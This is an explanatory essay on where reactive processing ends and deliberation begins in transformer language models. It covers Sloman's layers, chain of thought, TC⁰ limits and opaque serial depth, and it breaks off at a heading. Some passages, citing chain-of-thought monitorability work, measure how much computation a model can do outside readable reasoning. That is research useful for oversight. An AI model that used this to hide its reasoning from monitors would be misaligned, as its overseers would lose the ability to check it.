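# Where the boundary between reactive and deliberative processing falls in language models that reason in chain of thought

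## Reactive and deliberative layers, and how a language model produces text

Layered theories of mind classify the mechanisms behind behaviour by how they produce a response. A reactive mechanism maps the present input and internal state directly to a response. A deliberative mechanism first represents possibilities that are not actual, compares them, and chooses on that basis. Philosophers and AI researchers drew this distinction with animals and robots in mind, and it fits somewhat awkwardly onto large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks produce text one small piece at a time, and many of them now write long passages of intermediate reasoning before they answer. The passages often look like deliberation, with one approach proposed, found faulty and replaced by another. Yet each piece of text comes from one fixed run of computation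 through the network, which looks much more like a reflex. Deciding where the reactive part of such a system ends, and whether it has a deliberative part at all, requires a clear account of both the layers and how the network works.

### Sloman's three layers

Aaron Sloman, who worked on philosophy and AI at the University of Birmingham, speculated in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996) that the human mind contains three sorts of control, which might have evolved at different times. His proposal described the mind's overall structure and left the details open.

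The reactive layer is the oldest. Information comes in through the senses, spreads through dedicated parallel circuits, and produces movement or some internal change. Each response happens as soon as its triggering condition holds, unless another reactive mechanism inhibits it. Sloman's example is a hand moving smoothly to a cup, guided by the eyes. A reactive system can learn and can settle conflicts between rival responses, but on his account it cannot explicitly represent several possible actions, evaluate them and pick one before acting.

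The deliberative layer lets an animal try out plans on an internal model before acting, which helps when it has no ready response. A plan with K choices among N kinds of step has about N^K variants, so ten choices among five kinds give nearly ten million. Trying them out in the world would be slow and sometimes fatal. Comparing them internally requires a memory that can hold temporary structures, such as two rival plans, side by side for long enough to compare them. Sloman treats this memory as the core difference between the deliberative and reactive layers. Sloman adds that a chess player working out a move will often stare at the board and use it as an extension of short-term memory, while a more advanced player can work out the move mentally. A language model's written reasoning can be compared to the board, as text that extends its short-term memory.

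The third layer, meta-management, monitors and evaluates the deliberative processes and sometimes redirects them. A person uses it when they notice they have made no progress on a crossword clue after an hour and give up. Deliberative processing can also become reactive with practice. A learner driver thinks through each gear change, but after some months changes gear without thinking about it.

Two of Sloman's later remarks make the scheme harder to apply. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) held that all three layers are ultimately built out of reactive mechanisms. If so, a system made entirely of automatic responses may still be able to deliberate, depending on what those responses do together. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman noted that researchers put the boundary in different places. Some apply the word "deliberative" to any component that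 evaluates two possible actions and selects one, including a neural network in which several activation patterns compete and the strongest wins. He preferred to call that "proto-deliberative" and kept the full word for mechanisms that can consider and compare alternative actions of several steps. He did not think any one boundary was correct, but he thought that people who disagree about it without noticing will misunderstand each other.

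According to the same 2004 paper, behaviour alone may not show whether a system is reactive or deliberative, because a suitably trained reactive system can produce the same output as a deliberative one if it stores far more special cases. A language model trained on an enormous body of human text could have stored many such cases. Sensible-looking plans are therefore weak evidence of deliberation, and the detailed tests have to examine the mechanism.

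### From a prompt to the next token

When a user types "The Colosseum is in", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers set during training. The vectors enter the bottom of the network in order, one for each position in the text. The network is a transformer, the design used in nearly all leading language models.

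A transformer is a stack of layers, usually dozens of them. At every layer each position has its own vector, the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the standard description of what a layer does. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the hidden states that come up from the layer below, it has two steps:

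h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The result h″ goes to the next layer. Because each component adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, what a low layer computes can still be present at the top.

Attention moves information between positions. The network computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. In the example, attention can move information that lower layers computed at "Colosseum" to the position of "in". The other component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as often retrieving facts, so the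 step from the Colosseum to Rome may well happen there.

The network's final layer converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. "Rome" might get most of the probability and "Italy" some of the rest. After this forward pass, a separate sampling step outside the network either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or takes the most likely one. Scoring many candidates at once and selecting one is close to the competition that Sloman called proto-deliberative. It is harder to tell whether earlier layers do anything more deliberative than this.

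*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the model outputs one token and then takes the whole sequence so far, including that token, as input for the next. In practice, the software avoids most of this repetition. Later positions can't affect earlier ones, so the keys and values at earlier positions don't change. The software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the newest position at each step.

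### The one route back down

Information in an ordinary transformer therefore travels through only two channels, which Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) describe in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. Through attention, a hidden state at one layer can influence the next layer up, at its own position and at later positions. Through the sampled token, the top layer can influence the bottom layer at the next position. A result that first appears at layer 30 can thus reach layer 5 only if the network encodes it in the token it emits.

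The token channel carries very little information. One choice out of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a hidden state in a large model consists of thousands of numbers. Sampling also discards the rest of the probability distribution. If the model outputs "Rome", the bottom layer of the next pass receives no information that "Italy" was a close second.

More than the text carries over from one token to the next. The key-value cache stores information from every earlier hidden state, and the model uses it constantly when processing later positions. However, each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. For example, the output of layer 30 at one position is available to layer 31 at the next position, but not to layers 1 to 30.

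*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) shows how this can cause an error in an ordinary conversation. A user told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals. The model gave advice for a river bank. Asked next whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it replied that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues explain the error using earlier work on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, in which the hidden state at the word "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and represented a river bank only in deep ones. When the model processes later words, their shallow layers cannot access the resolved meaning and can fall back on the more common association of banks with ATMs. This explanation is plausible for the Gemini conversation, though the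 experiments behind it used a different model. Mozer and colleagues say that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to the error. The restriction on information flow still remains in any model of the ordinary design.

The number of layers also limits how many sequential steps of computation a model can perform in one pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes this computation as a circuit that gets wider with a longer input but gets deeper only when the model produces a token and feeds it back in.

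### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. Users first obtained it by putting worked examples before a question or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and models then did markedly better on complex problems. The mechanics above suggest that this helps because each written token starts a new pass from the first layer, with an earlier result now available to every layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain as a form of working memory and argues that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a transformer has to pass through it.

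Developers train reasoning models to write such text at length without special prompting. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and the training procedure makes the successful ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such procedure in detail. The company gave a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, a template that asked for a reasoning process between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and simple rules scored them for correct answers and use of the tags, but not for the content of the reasoning. The procedure then subtracted the group's mean from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, every token of a right response receives a value of about +1.7 and every token of a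 wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore made whatever the model wrote before a correct answer more probable, along with the answer itself.

During training, the responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek-AI raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through, which fits the view that writing out the text helps the model reach correct answers. The responses came to include alternative approaches and checks of earlier steps, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

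This first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, and accepted a slight loss in performance. The reasoning that a user sees was therefore shaped partly by training for readability, as well as by training for correct answers. A passage that begins with "wait" may reflect a real change of approach in the computation, or a style that training has made common.

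Two transcripts in the paper by Mozer and colleagues show how the chain can serve as memory and how it can fail to. In each, a user asked a version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The fast version answered "lower" to 60 and later "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The thinking version wrote in its reasoning that it had picked 42, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower". Single transcripts can't show how often this happens, but the second one shows that a model can write down information and then not use it.

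### Looking inside the network

Since behaviour and written reasoning can both mislead, much of the evidence comes from two methods of examining hidden states.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the next move in a game, from a layer's hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used the name for linear ones. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on hidden states with no causal connection to the output.

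Activation patching tests for that connection. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers save hidden activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", insert them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Depending on the direction of the swap, the result can show that the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour or necessary to maintain it, but only for the difference between the two prompts.

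These tools let researchers study two questions that the mechanics leave open. The first is whether a single forward pass is purely reactive. It runs automatically through a fixed number of layers, as a reflex would, but Sloman holds that deliberation itself consists of reactive parts, and the hidden states might represent and compare several possibilities before any token appears. The second is whether the model compares possibilities in the written chain, which provides the kind of temporary memory a deliberative layer needs, or only records there, more or less accurately, a choice the network has already made.

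## Criteria for telling deliberative from reactive mechanisms

Sloman's definitions are a good place to start when looking for deliberation in a network, because they describe mechanisms rather than behaviour or conscious experience. They are spread over papers from many years, so anyone applying them to a language model must first collect them and fit them together.

### Sloman's definitions

Researchers use "reactive" in a narrow and a broad sense. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman notes that some restrict it to systems with no internal state, whose response depends only on the current input. He finds such systems of little interest because they could not learn or change their goals. In the broad sense, a reactive system can sense and alter its internal state as well as its surroundings, but it can't represent past or future situations, or sequences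 of actions it might take.

Sloman holds that the vast majority of organisms have only reactive mechanisms in this broad sense, and that many people underestimate what such mechanisms can do. He was surprised to read that a purely reactive robot could move towards a visible target but would be helpless if an obstacle blocked its path, since he had taught students for years how such robots go round obstacles.

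Sloman counts proto-deliberative systems as a special subset of reactive ones. In an animal with such a system, a threat may trigger both fighting and fleeing, and the stronger response suppresses the weaker, but the system does not represent what would happen if the animal fought.

In the 2010 paper, a fully deliberative system can also describe how its options differ. These options may be sequences of actions, rival explanations or rival predictions, so deliberation includes working out why a car won't start as well as deciding where to drive it. The representations of the options must have variable structure, since one plan might have three steps and another seven. The system constructs these representations rather than simply having sensors trigger them. It may need complex comparisons to select one, which it may then store for later use.

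Many intermediate cases lie between reactive and fully deliberative systems. Sloman refers readers to an unpublished working document, *Requirements for a Fully Deliberative Architecture* (2006), for a collection of them. He treats possible designs as a space, not a single scale. In his 1996 paper, some changes within that space are gradual, such as an increase in processing speed, while others are jumps, such as adding a notation that allows nested structures of unlimited depth or adding deliberative capabilities to a reactive architecture. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), he recommends comparing designs through structured descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses, as the more useful consumer reports do, and not necessarily through a number.

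A list of separate criteria works better than a single scale, which would mislead when mechanisms have different deliberative abilities. For example, one navigation program might store three routes and compare their travel times, while another might build a new route from any set of streets but keep only one route at a time. Each has an ability the other lacks, and it isn't obvious which is closer to full deliberation.

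### Six criteria

A mechanism can be deliberative in any of these respects:

1. It represents situations or actions that are not actual.
2. It represents several options and compares them before choosing.
3. It builds new options from reusable parts.
4. It holds intermediate results in a temporary store.
5. It takes more steps on harder problems.
6. It can abandon an option and return to an earlier one.

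The first four criteria come from Sloman's definitions. The last two come mainly from computer science, particularly the study of search algorithms, which look for a solution by trying possibilities in some order.

Representing what is not actual is difficult because a representation of an action could easily set off the action. An animal considering a jump from a ledge must be able to represent the jump without starting it. Sloman's 2008 paper describes an architecture that can hold information in an "encapsulated" mode, which prevents it from having its normal effects. He lists planning, counterfactual reasoning and storytelling among the uses of this mode. Criterion 1 should therefore require some separation between representing a possibility and acting on it.

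Philosophers also treat comparing options as central to deliberation. Kapitan, in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986), defines deliberation as practical reasoning aimed at choosing a course of action, in which the agent presumes that two or more courses are open. The presumption may be false, as when a traveller weighs the train against the bus without knowing that the train is cancelled. Kapitan also requires the agent to presume that the choice is up to them. Sloman's definitions do not include this requirement, and criterion 2 omits it because it would be very hard to test in a neural network.

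Criterion 3 comes from Sloman's 1996 account, in which a deliberative system assembles a new combination of actions when no ready response fits. This requires parts that keep their meaning when the system rearranges them. The 2008 paper draws a related distinction between scalar and structural information. A scalar, such as a level of hunger, can only go up or down. Structural information describes objects with parts and relations, so "the cup is on the book" and "the book is on the cup" contain the same parts but describe different situations.

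Sloman called the temporary store the core difference between the two kinds of system. He added that a deliberative mechanism uses the same general facility for many tasks, so the tasks can compete for its limited capacity. A reactive circuit dedicated to one job doesn't have this problem. If adding a second task makes a system worse at comparing plans, that is some evidence that both tasks share a store.

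The definitions in Sloman's 1996 and 2010 papers do not explicitly require a system to take more steps on harder problems, although his description of AI planners comes close. A planner checks whether it has reached its goal and, if it hasn't, selects a way to extend its incomplete solution. A system that repeats this loop until it succeeds will take fewer steps on easy problems than on hard ones. But criterion 5 is weak evidence of deliberation by itself, because many simple procedures also take longer on larger inputs. For example, a program that adds up a shopping bill takes more steps when the bill is longer, even though it compares no options.

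Computer scientists call the behaviour in criterion 6 backtracking. Someone who reaches a dead end in a maze goes back to the last junction and tries another path, which requires some record of the junction and of the paths already tried. Sloman says that a deliberative mechanism creates and evaluates possibilities, some of which it then rejects. But he assigns the general ability to abort or suspend a line of thought to his third layer, meta-management. Criterion 6 doesn't require that layer, because a simple search program can backtrack by a fixed rule without monitoring itself.

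The six criteria don't carry equal weight. A person who holds two short routes in mind and picks the quicker one has deliberated, even if the comparison takes the same time for any pair of routes and the person never reconsiders. Similarly, a mechanism that meets criteria 1 to 4 but fails 5 and 6 can still deliberate about problems of limited size. A mechanism that meets only 5 and 6 might be doing something other than deliberating, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it bumps into a wall, reverses and sets off at another angle.

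### Fast and slow, model-free and model-based

Psychologists and researchers in reinforcement learning draw similar distinctions, and they don't always put the line in the same place.

Dual-process theories in psychology separate fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking that relies on working memory. *The Deliberation Taboo*, a preprint about how cognitive science treats thought, describes deliberation as conscious and attentive, and contrasts it with operations that can become automatic, such as parsing sentences. But Sloman's 1996 paper suggests that a listener may have to construct and compare several temporary interpretations of a complex sentence. If so, a fast process that people don't notice would include something analogous to deliberation.

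Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, distinguishes model-free from model-based choice. A common model-free system stores a number Q(s, a) for the value of each action a in each state s. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the system adjusts the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the maximum covers all actions a′ available in the new state. The system chooses the action with the highest stored number. This is close to proto-deliberative competition, since each number represents only a strength, not what the action would bring about.

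A model-based system has a model of where each action leads, and can calculate the values when it needs them:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, R is the reward for that transition, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Marvin Minsky gives an example that fits this scheme in *5.3 Deliberation*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*. Joan is in the street and has to choose between retreating and crossing. She has a rule for each, and both apply, so the rules alone don't determine which she should do. Minsky's simplest remedy is to add a predicted result to each rule. She will arrive a bit later if she retreats and slightly earlier if she crosses, but crossing may injure her.

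As an example of model-based calculation, suppose that being late is worth −1 to Joan, being early +1 and an injury −100, that crossing carries a 5% risk of injury, and that later outcomes don't matter. Retreating makes her late, so it is worth −1. Crossing is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05, so she retreats. If the approaching driver stops and the risk falls to zero, crossing is worth +1 and she immediately chooses to cross. A model-free system that had never encountered a stopped car would have no stored value for this situation.

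Suppose Joan makes the whole calculation in half a second, automatically and without noticing it. A dual-process theory would classify her choice as fast. In reinforcement learning it would be model-based. On Sloman's account it is an intermediate case. Joan predicts and compares two results that haven't happened, which goes beyond competition between strengths, but she chooses between two ready-made single steps rather than comparing longer sequences of actions. Minsky's own labels make the case harder to classify. In *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft of the same part of the book, he puts Joan's response to the oncoming car under learned reactions, and his example of deliberative thinking is her decision about what to say at a meeting.

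The six criteria leave out speed because it is weak evidence of whether a mechanism represented and compared options. Joan's case shows why we can't simply apply the dual-process distinction to language models by treating a single pass as fast and reactive and a written chain of thought as slow and deliberative.

### Four simpler systems

A thermostat does not meet criterion 1. Its setting of 20 degrees, in a room at 17, might count as a representation of a situation that is not actual, but the thermostat cannot hold that setting without acting on it, so it fails the requirement of separation. It also has no alternatives to compare. *Deliberation Everywhere*, a blog post that looks for deliberation in simple natural systems, similarly notes that a Venus flytrap can snap shut, and many animals can cringe from intense heat, without any computation that considers alternatives. Nor does the thermostat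 take more steps on harder problems. The heater runs longer in a colder room, but each decision to switch it on or off takes a single comparison.

An insect that is both hungry and threatened can either feed or flee. Budaev and colleagues (2018) describe a model of how an animal might settle such conflicts, with separate circuits for fear, hunger, thirst and other drives. Each circuit has a graded level of activation, and active circuits suppress one another through lateral inhibition until only one prevails.

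In a simplified version with invented numbers, fear starts at 0.8 and hunger at 0.6. Each round lowers each level by half of the other's, to a minimum of zero. After one round, fear is at 0.5 and hunger at 0.2. After two, fear is at 0.4 and hunger at zero, and the insect flees. If fear had started at 0.7, hunger would have taken three rounds to reach zero. Even a mechanism this simple takes more steps when the starting levels are closer, which is another reason not to rely on criterion 5 alone.

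The competing drives fail criterion 1. Fear in this model is a push towards fleeing, with no separate representation of what fleeing would lead to, so the mechanism compares the strengths of drives rather than represented options. If the insect goes back to feeding once the threat has passed, it does so because hunger is now the strongest drive, and it needs no record of an option it had set aside. Some real insects may well have other mechanisms that do more than this.

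A chess program with tree search clearly meets nearly all the criteria. It tries a legal move on a copy of the board, then the opponent's possible replies, and so on to some depth. A scoring rule evaluates the position at the end of each line. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead gives 30⁴ = 810,000 lines, nearly all of them new combinations of familiar moves.

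The program tries moves on a copy without moving a piece in the game, which is the separation that criterion 1 requires. It keeps the current line and the best result so far in memory. It also backtracks. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees a score of +1, then starts on a second move and finds that one reply would bring the score down to −3. It can drop the second move without examining any other reply, because the opponent would never allow anything better than −3. A program meets criterion 5 if it adjusts its search depth to the difficulty, for example by searching deeper when the best move keeps changing. One that always looks exactly four turns ahead does not meet it.

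| Criterion | Thermostat | Insect with competing drives | Chess program with tree search | Lookup table of its moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Represents what is not actual | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Compares several options | No | Only strengths | Yes | No |
| 3. Builds new options from parts | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Temporary store | No | Only the levels of the drives | Yes | No |
| 5. More steps on harder problems | No | Yes, when drives are close | In many programs | No |
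| 6. Abandons an option and returns | No | No | Yes | No |

### The lookup table

The last column of the table describes an imaginary machine that plays chess from a lookup table. To make the lookup table, someone runs the chess program on every possible position and records its move. The machine then plays by finding the current position and making the recorded move. It plays exactly as the original program does, but without searching ahead. The lookup table has entries for positions that aren't on the board, but the machine doesn't consult them when it chooses its move. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar machine famous in 1981, when he imagined one that held conversations from a stored list to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour.

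The chess program deliberates on either view, but the lookup table does so only if deliberation is defined by behaviour rather than process. The main argument for the behavioural view is that nobody could build the table, because chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. Any real machine that plays well in a very wide range of positions must use a more compact method than looking up answers, so good behaviour across many new cases is evidence about the process behind it.

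A machine that uses general rules instead of storing every case isn't necessarily deliberative, because those rules may map positions to moves without considering alternatives. The two chess machines also differ in how they respond when the task changes. If knights may no longer move backwards, a programmer can alter one rule in the search program, and it will look for good moves under the new rules. The table will keep producing the old moves, including illegal ones, until someone recomputes it. Deliberation does seem to have taken place when the program filled in the table, but that makes it part of the table's history, just as an experienced driver's gear changes go back to decisions the driver no longer makes.

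The process view is better for these reasons, and Sloman also holds it. His 2010 paper recommends starting from designs, which include internal states and processes that an observer can't necessarily identify from outside. Behaviour is then evidence about the mechanism, and this evidence is strongest when the situation is new and someone has changed the task so that stored answers can't cover it.

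A language model lies somewhere between the two chess machines. Its parameters can't hold an answer for every possible prompt, so the model must generalise, but an outsider usually can't tell how close a prompt is to something the model has stored.

### What a transformer's design settles

The 2010 paper lists "systems running feed-forward neural nets" among its examples of reactive systems. A feed-forward network passes information from input to output without loops, and a single pass through a transformer fits that description. That isn't enough to classify the pass as reactive. Sloman gave the example seven years before researchers introduced the transformer, to illustrate systems that can't represent situations they aren't sensing. Whether a large transformer can represent such situations is an empirical question.

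The architecture settles criterion 5. A model with 80 layers applies all 80 to produce the next token, whether the prompt is "2 + 2 =" or a difficult geometry problem. It may reach an easy answer in an early layer and carry it through the rest unchanged, but it can't add layers for a harder problem. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to process in each layer, but doesn't increase the number of layers.

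A single pass fails criterion 6 for a similar reason. Information moves only upwards during a pass, so if layer 40 computes that an option is bad, the network can't return to layer 10 and run the same layers on a different option. It could process both options side by side, and a high layer could then favour the one that seemed weaker in the lower layers. Training could also have produced a second set of layers that performs the same computation as the first, which would allow one more attempt. In either case the number of attempts has a fixed limit, and the network can't keep trying until something works. These limits apply to a single pass, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can produce more tokens for a harder problem and can write that an earlier approach was better.

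The architecture leaves the other four criteria open, but it suggests what evidence would bear on each. Hidden states can contain information that isn't in the prompt, as when the network retrieves "Rome" from a sentence about the Colosseum. But the Colosseum's location is a fact about the actual world. To meet criterion 1, a hidden state would have to represent something like a chess move no one has made, or a word the model might use several tokens later, without immediately pushing the output towards it.

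For criterion 2, evidence of comparison would have to show that the network represents at least two options and something about where each leads, and that altering this information changes the choice. The final scores over the vocabulary aren't enough, since they are only strengths, like the levels of fear and hunger. Activation patching can in principle provide this evidence, and experiments on lookahead have tried it. The options can be things other than outputs, such as two readings of the word "bank", in which case the network would have to do more than pick the more common reading.

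A language model could meet criterion 3 even though its hidden state is a list of numbers, because a long list of numbers can encode parts and relations, just as the numbers in a computer's memory can encode a map. Sloman's 2008 paper describes most neural networks as restricted to information in changing scalar parameters, which makes language models appear to fail the criterion. Evidence that a network meets it would be that the network represents the same part in the same way in different combinations and can use combinations absent from its training.

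The architecture comes closest to guaranteeing criterion 4, since the hidden states and the key-value cache are temporary stores that the network can use for any task. It is uncertain whether the network ever holds rival options there long enough to compare them.

A forward pass that met all four criteria would be one of Sloman's intermediate cases. It could deliberate, but only about problems whose comparisons fit within its layers, and results from complexity theory limit how large those problems can be.

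## How many sequential steps fit in one forward pass

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. Someone working alone adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to that total, and so on, so each addition has to wait for the one before. Four people could instead add one pair each, then two of them could add the four results in pairs, and one could add the last two totals. They still do seven additions, but in three rounds. Some calculations can be rearranged in this way and others apparently can't. The difference matters for a transformer because a forward pass does a huge number of operations in parallel but has a fixed number of layers.

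### Circuit depth

Complexity theorists describe such calculations as circuits, which are networks of simple operations, called gates, in which results only move forward. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven gates whether they are added one at a time or in pairs, but the depth is seven with the first method and three with the second. With a separate processor for every gate, the time needed would depend only on the depth, so depth measures how much of the work must be done in sequence.

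The depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest circuit that solves it within some size limit. Without a limit, a circuit could store the answer to every possible input, like the chess machine with the lookup table. Theorists usually require polynomial size, which means the number of gates can grow like n² or n³ for inputs of length n, but not like 2ⁿ.

### What a transformer can solve without writing

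Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. The depth is the same whether the input has 100 tokens or 100,000. These circuits use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. The class of problems that such circuits solve is called TC⁰.

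The main assumption is that each number inside the network has only about log n bits of precision when the input has n tokens. That is enough to identify any position in the text (17 bits can number 128,000 tokens) but far too little to store the whole text in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision, which real models don't have. Merrill and Sabharwal also required the circuits to be uniform, meaning that one program using very little memory can generate the circuit for every input length.

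If widely believed conjectures hold, TC⁰ excludes many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, such as systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal also list a general form of AI planning among the problems that a transformer can't solve exactly at every size. They attribute this limit to the parallel design that makes transformers efficient to train, and suspect that any equally parallel design would have it.

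### What written steps add

The theorem covers a single forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much expressive power chains of different lengths add.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L), at most a slight gain |
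| About n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and possibly some others |
| Any polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states.

The last row requires a proof in each direction. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve every problem in P by having it imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at a given position on the tape. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve anything outside P.

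The imitation uses a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, a position can't attend to itself, and the network can normalise selected parts of a hidden state separately. The upper limits in the table hold without these changes. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also say that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

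Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even a small increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0:

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) written steps, and ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and more. Some problem is therefore solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n. Earlier results about Turing machines could only separate n steps from n⁹. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues padded inputs with filler symbols, which lengthen an input without making the problem harder. This let them show that if two nearby step limits let transformers solve the same problems, much more distant limits would too, which the earlier results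 rule out. Unlike the claims about which problems lie outside TC⁰, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. But it doesn't identify any practical task that needs the extra steps.

### A ball under five cups

A shell game with five cups shows what written steps change. The ball starts under the cup in position 1, and someone swaps the cups in these pairs of positions:

1–3, 2–5, 3–4, 1–2, 4–5, 2–5, 1–3, 2–4

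A model that writes out its reasoning can record the ball's position after every swap: 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 2, 2, 4. For each new token it needs only the previous position and the next swap. This is easy in one pass, and just as easy after a thousand swaps. The game is a finite automaton with five states, so it belongs in the third row of the table.

A model that must answer immediately can't follow the ball one swap at a time, because each position depends on the one before, but it can combine neighbouring swaps before it knows where the ball is. Together, the first two swaps move a ball from 1 to 3, from 2 to 5, from 3 to 1 and from 5 to 2, and leave a ball at 4 in place. The network could compute a table like this for all four pairs of swaps at once, then combine the four tables into two and the two into one. The final table, reached after three rounds, correctly shows that a ball starting at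 1 ends at 4.

A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds and a million would take 20. The number grows slowly, but it does grow, and a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out. Nobody knows a method that uses the same number of rounds for every length, and most theorists believe there isn't one. (There is one for four cups or fewer, which is why the example has five.)

The faster method saves sequential steps by having the network work out where the ball would go from each of the five positions, including the four it isn't in.

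### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, but don't give a number for any particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, gives one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable step. If written tokens count as interpretable, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however long the chain of thought. Applying the same layers repeatedly would multiply that depth by the number of repetitions, and feeding hidden states back in place of words would multiply it by the number of unwritten steps.

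The definition allows two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or maximum. The other transforms a single number with a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

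The paper works through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the results | Apply ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9 sequential steps. Neurons in the same layer compute in parallel, so having four of them doesn't multiply the depth by four. Each of the two sums adds four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, each sum would take three rounds and the total would be 11.

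The same method applies to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. In 52 of them, attention covers only a limited window of recent tokens, and each has a depth of at most 185. The other ten attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of at most 165 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Reading in a token and computing the output scores add another 52. The bound is therefore:

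52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

At the maximum length of about 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17 and the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length adds only 20 to the bound.

The 11,662 steps are arithmetic operations, so the model can't necessarily make that many inferences in a row. Adding up 5,376 numbers, the size of this model's hidden state, takes 13 steps. The figure also depends on how cleverly someone builds the circuit. The DeepMind researchers' program for calculating the bound automatically gives 14,856 for the same model because it misses some shortcuts.

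### Redwood Research's version

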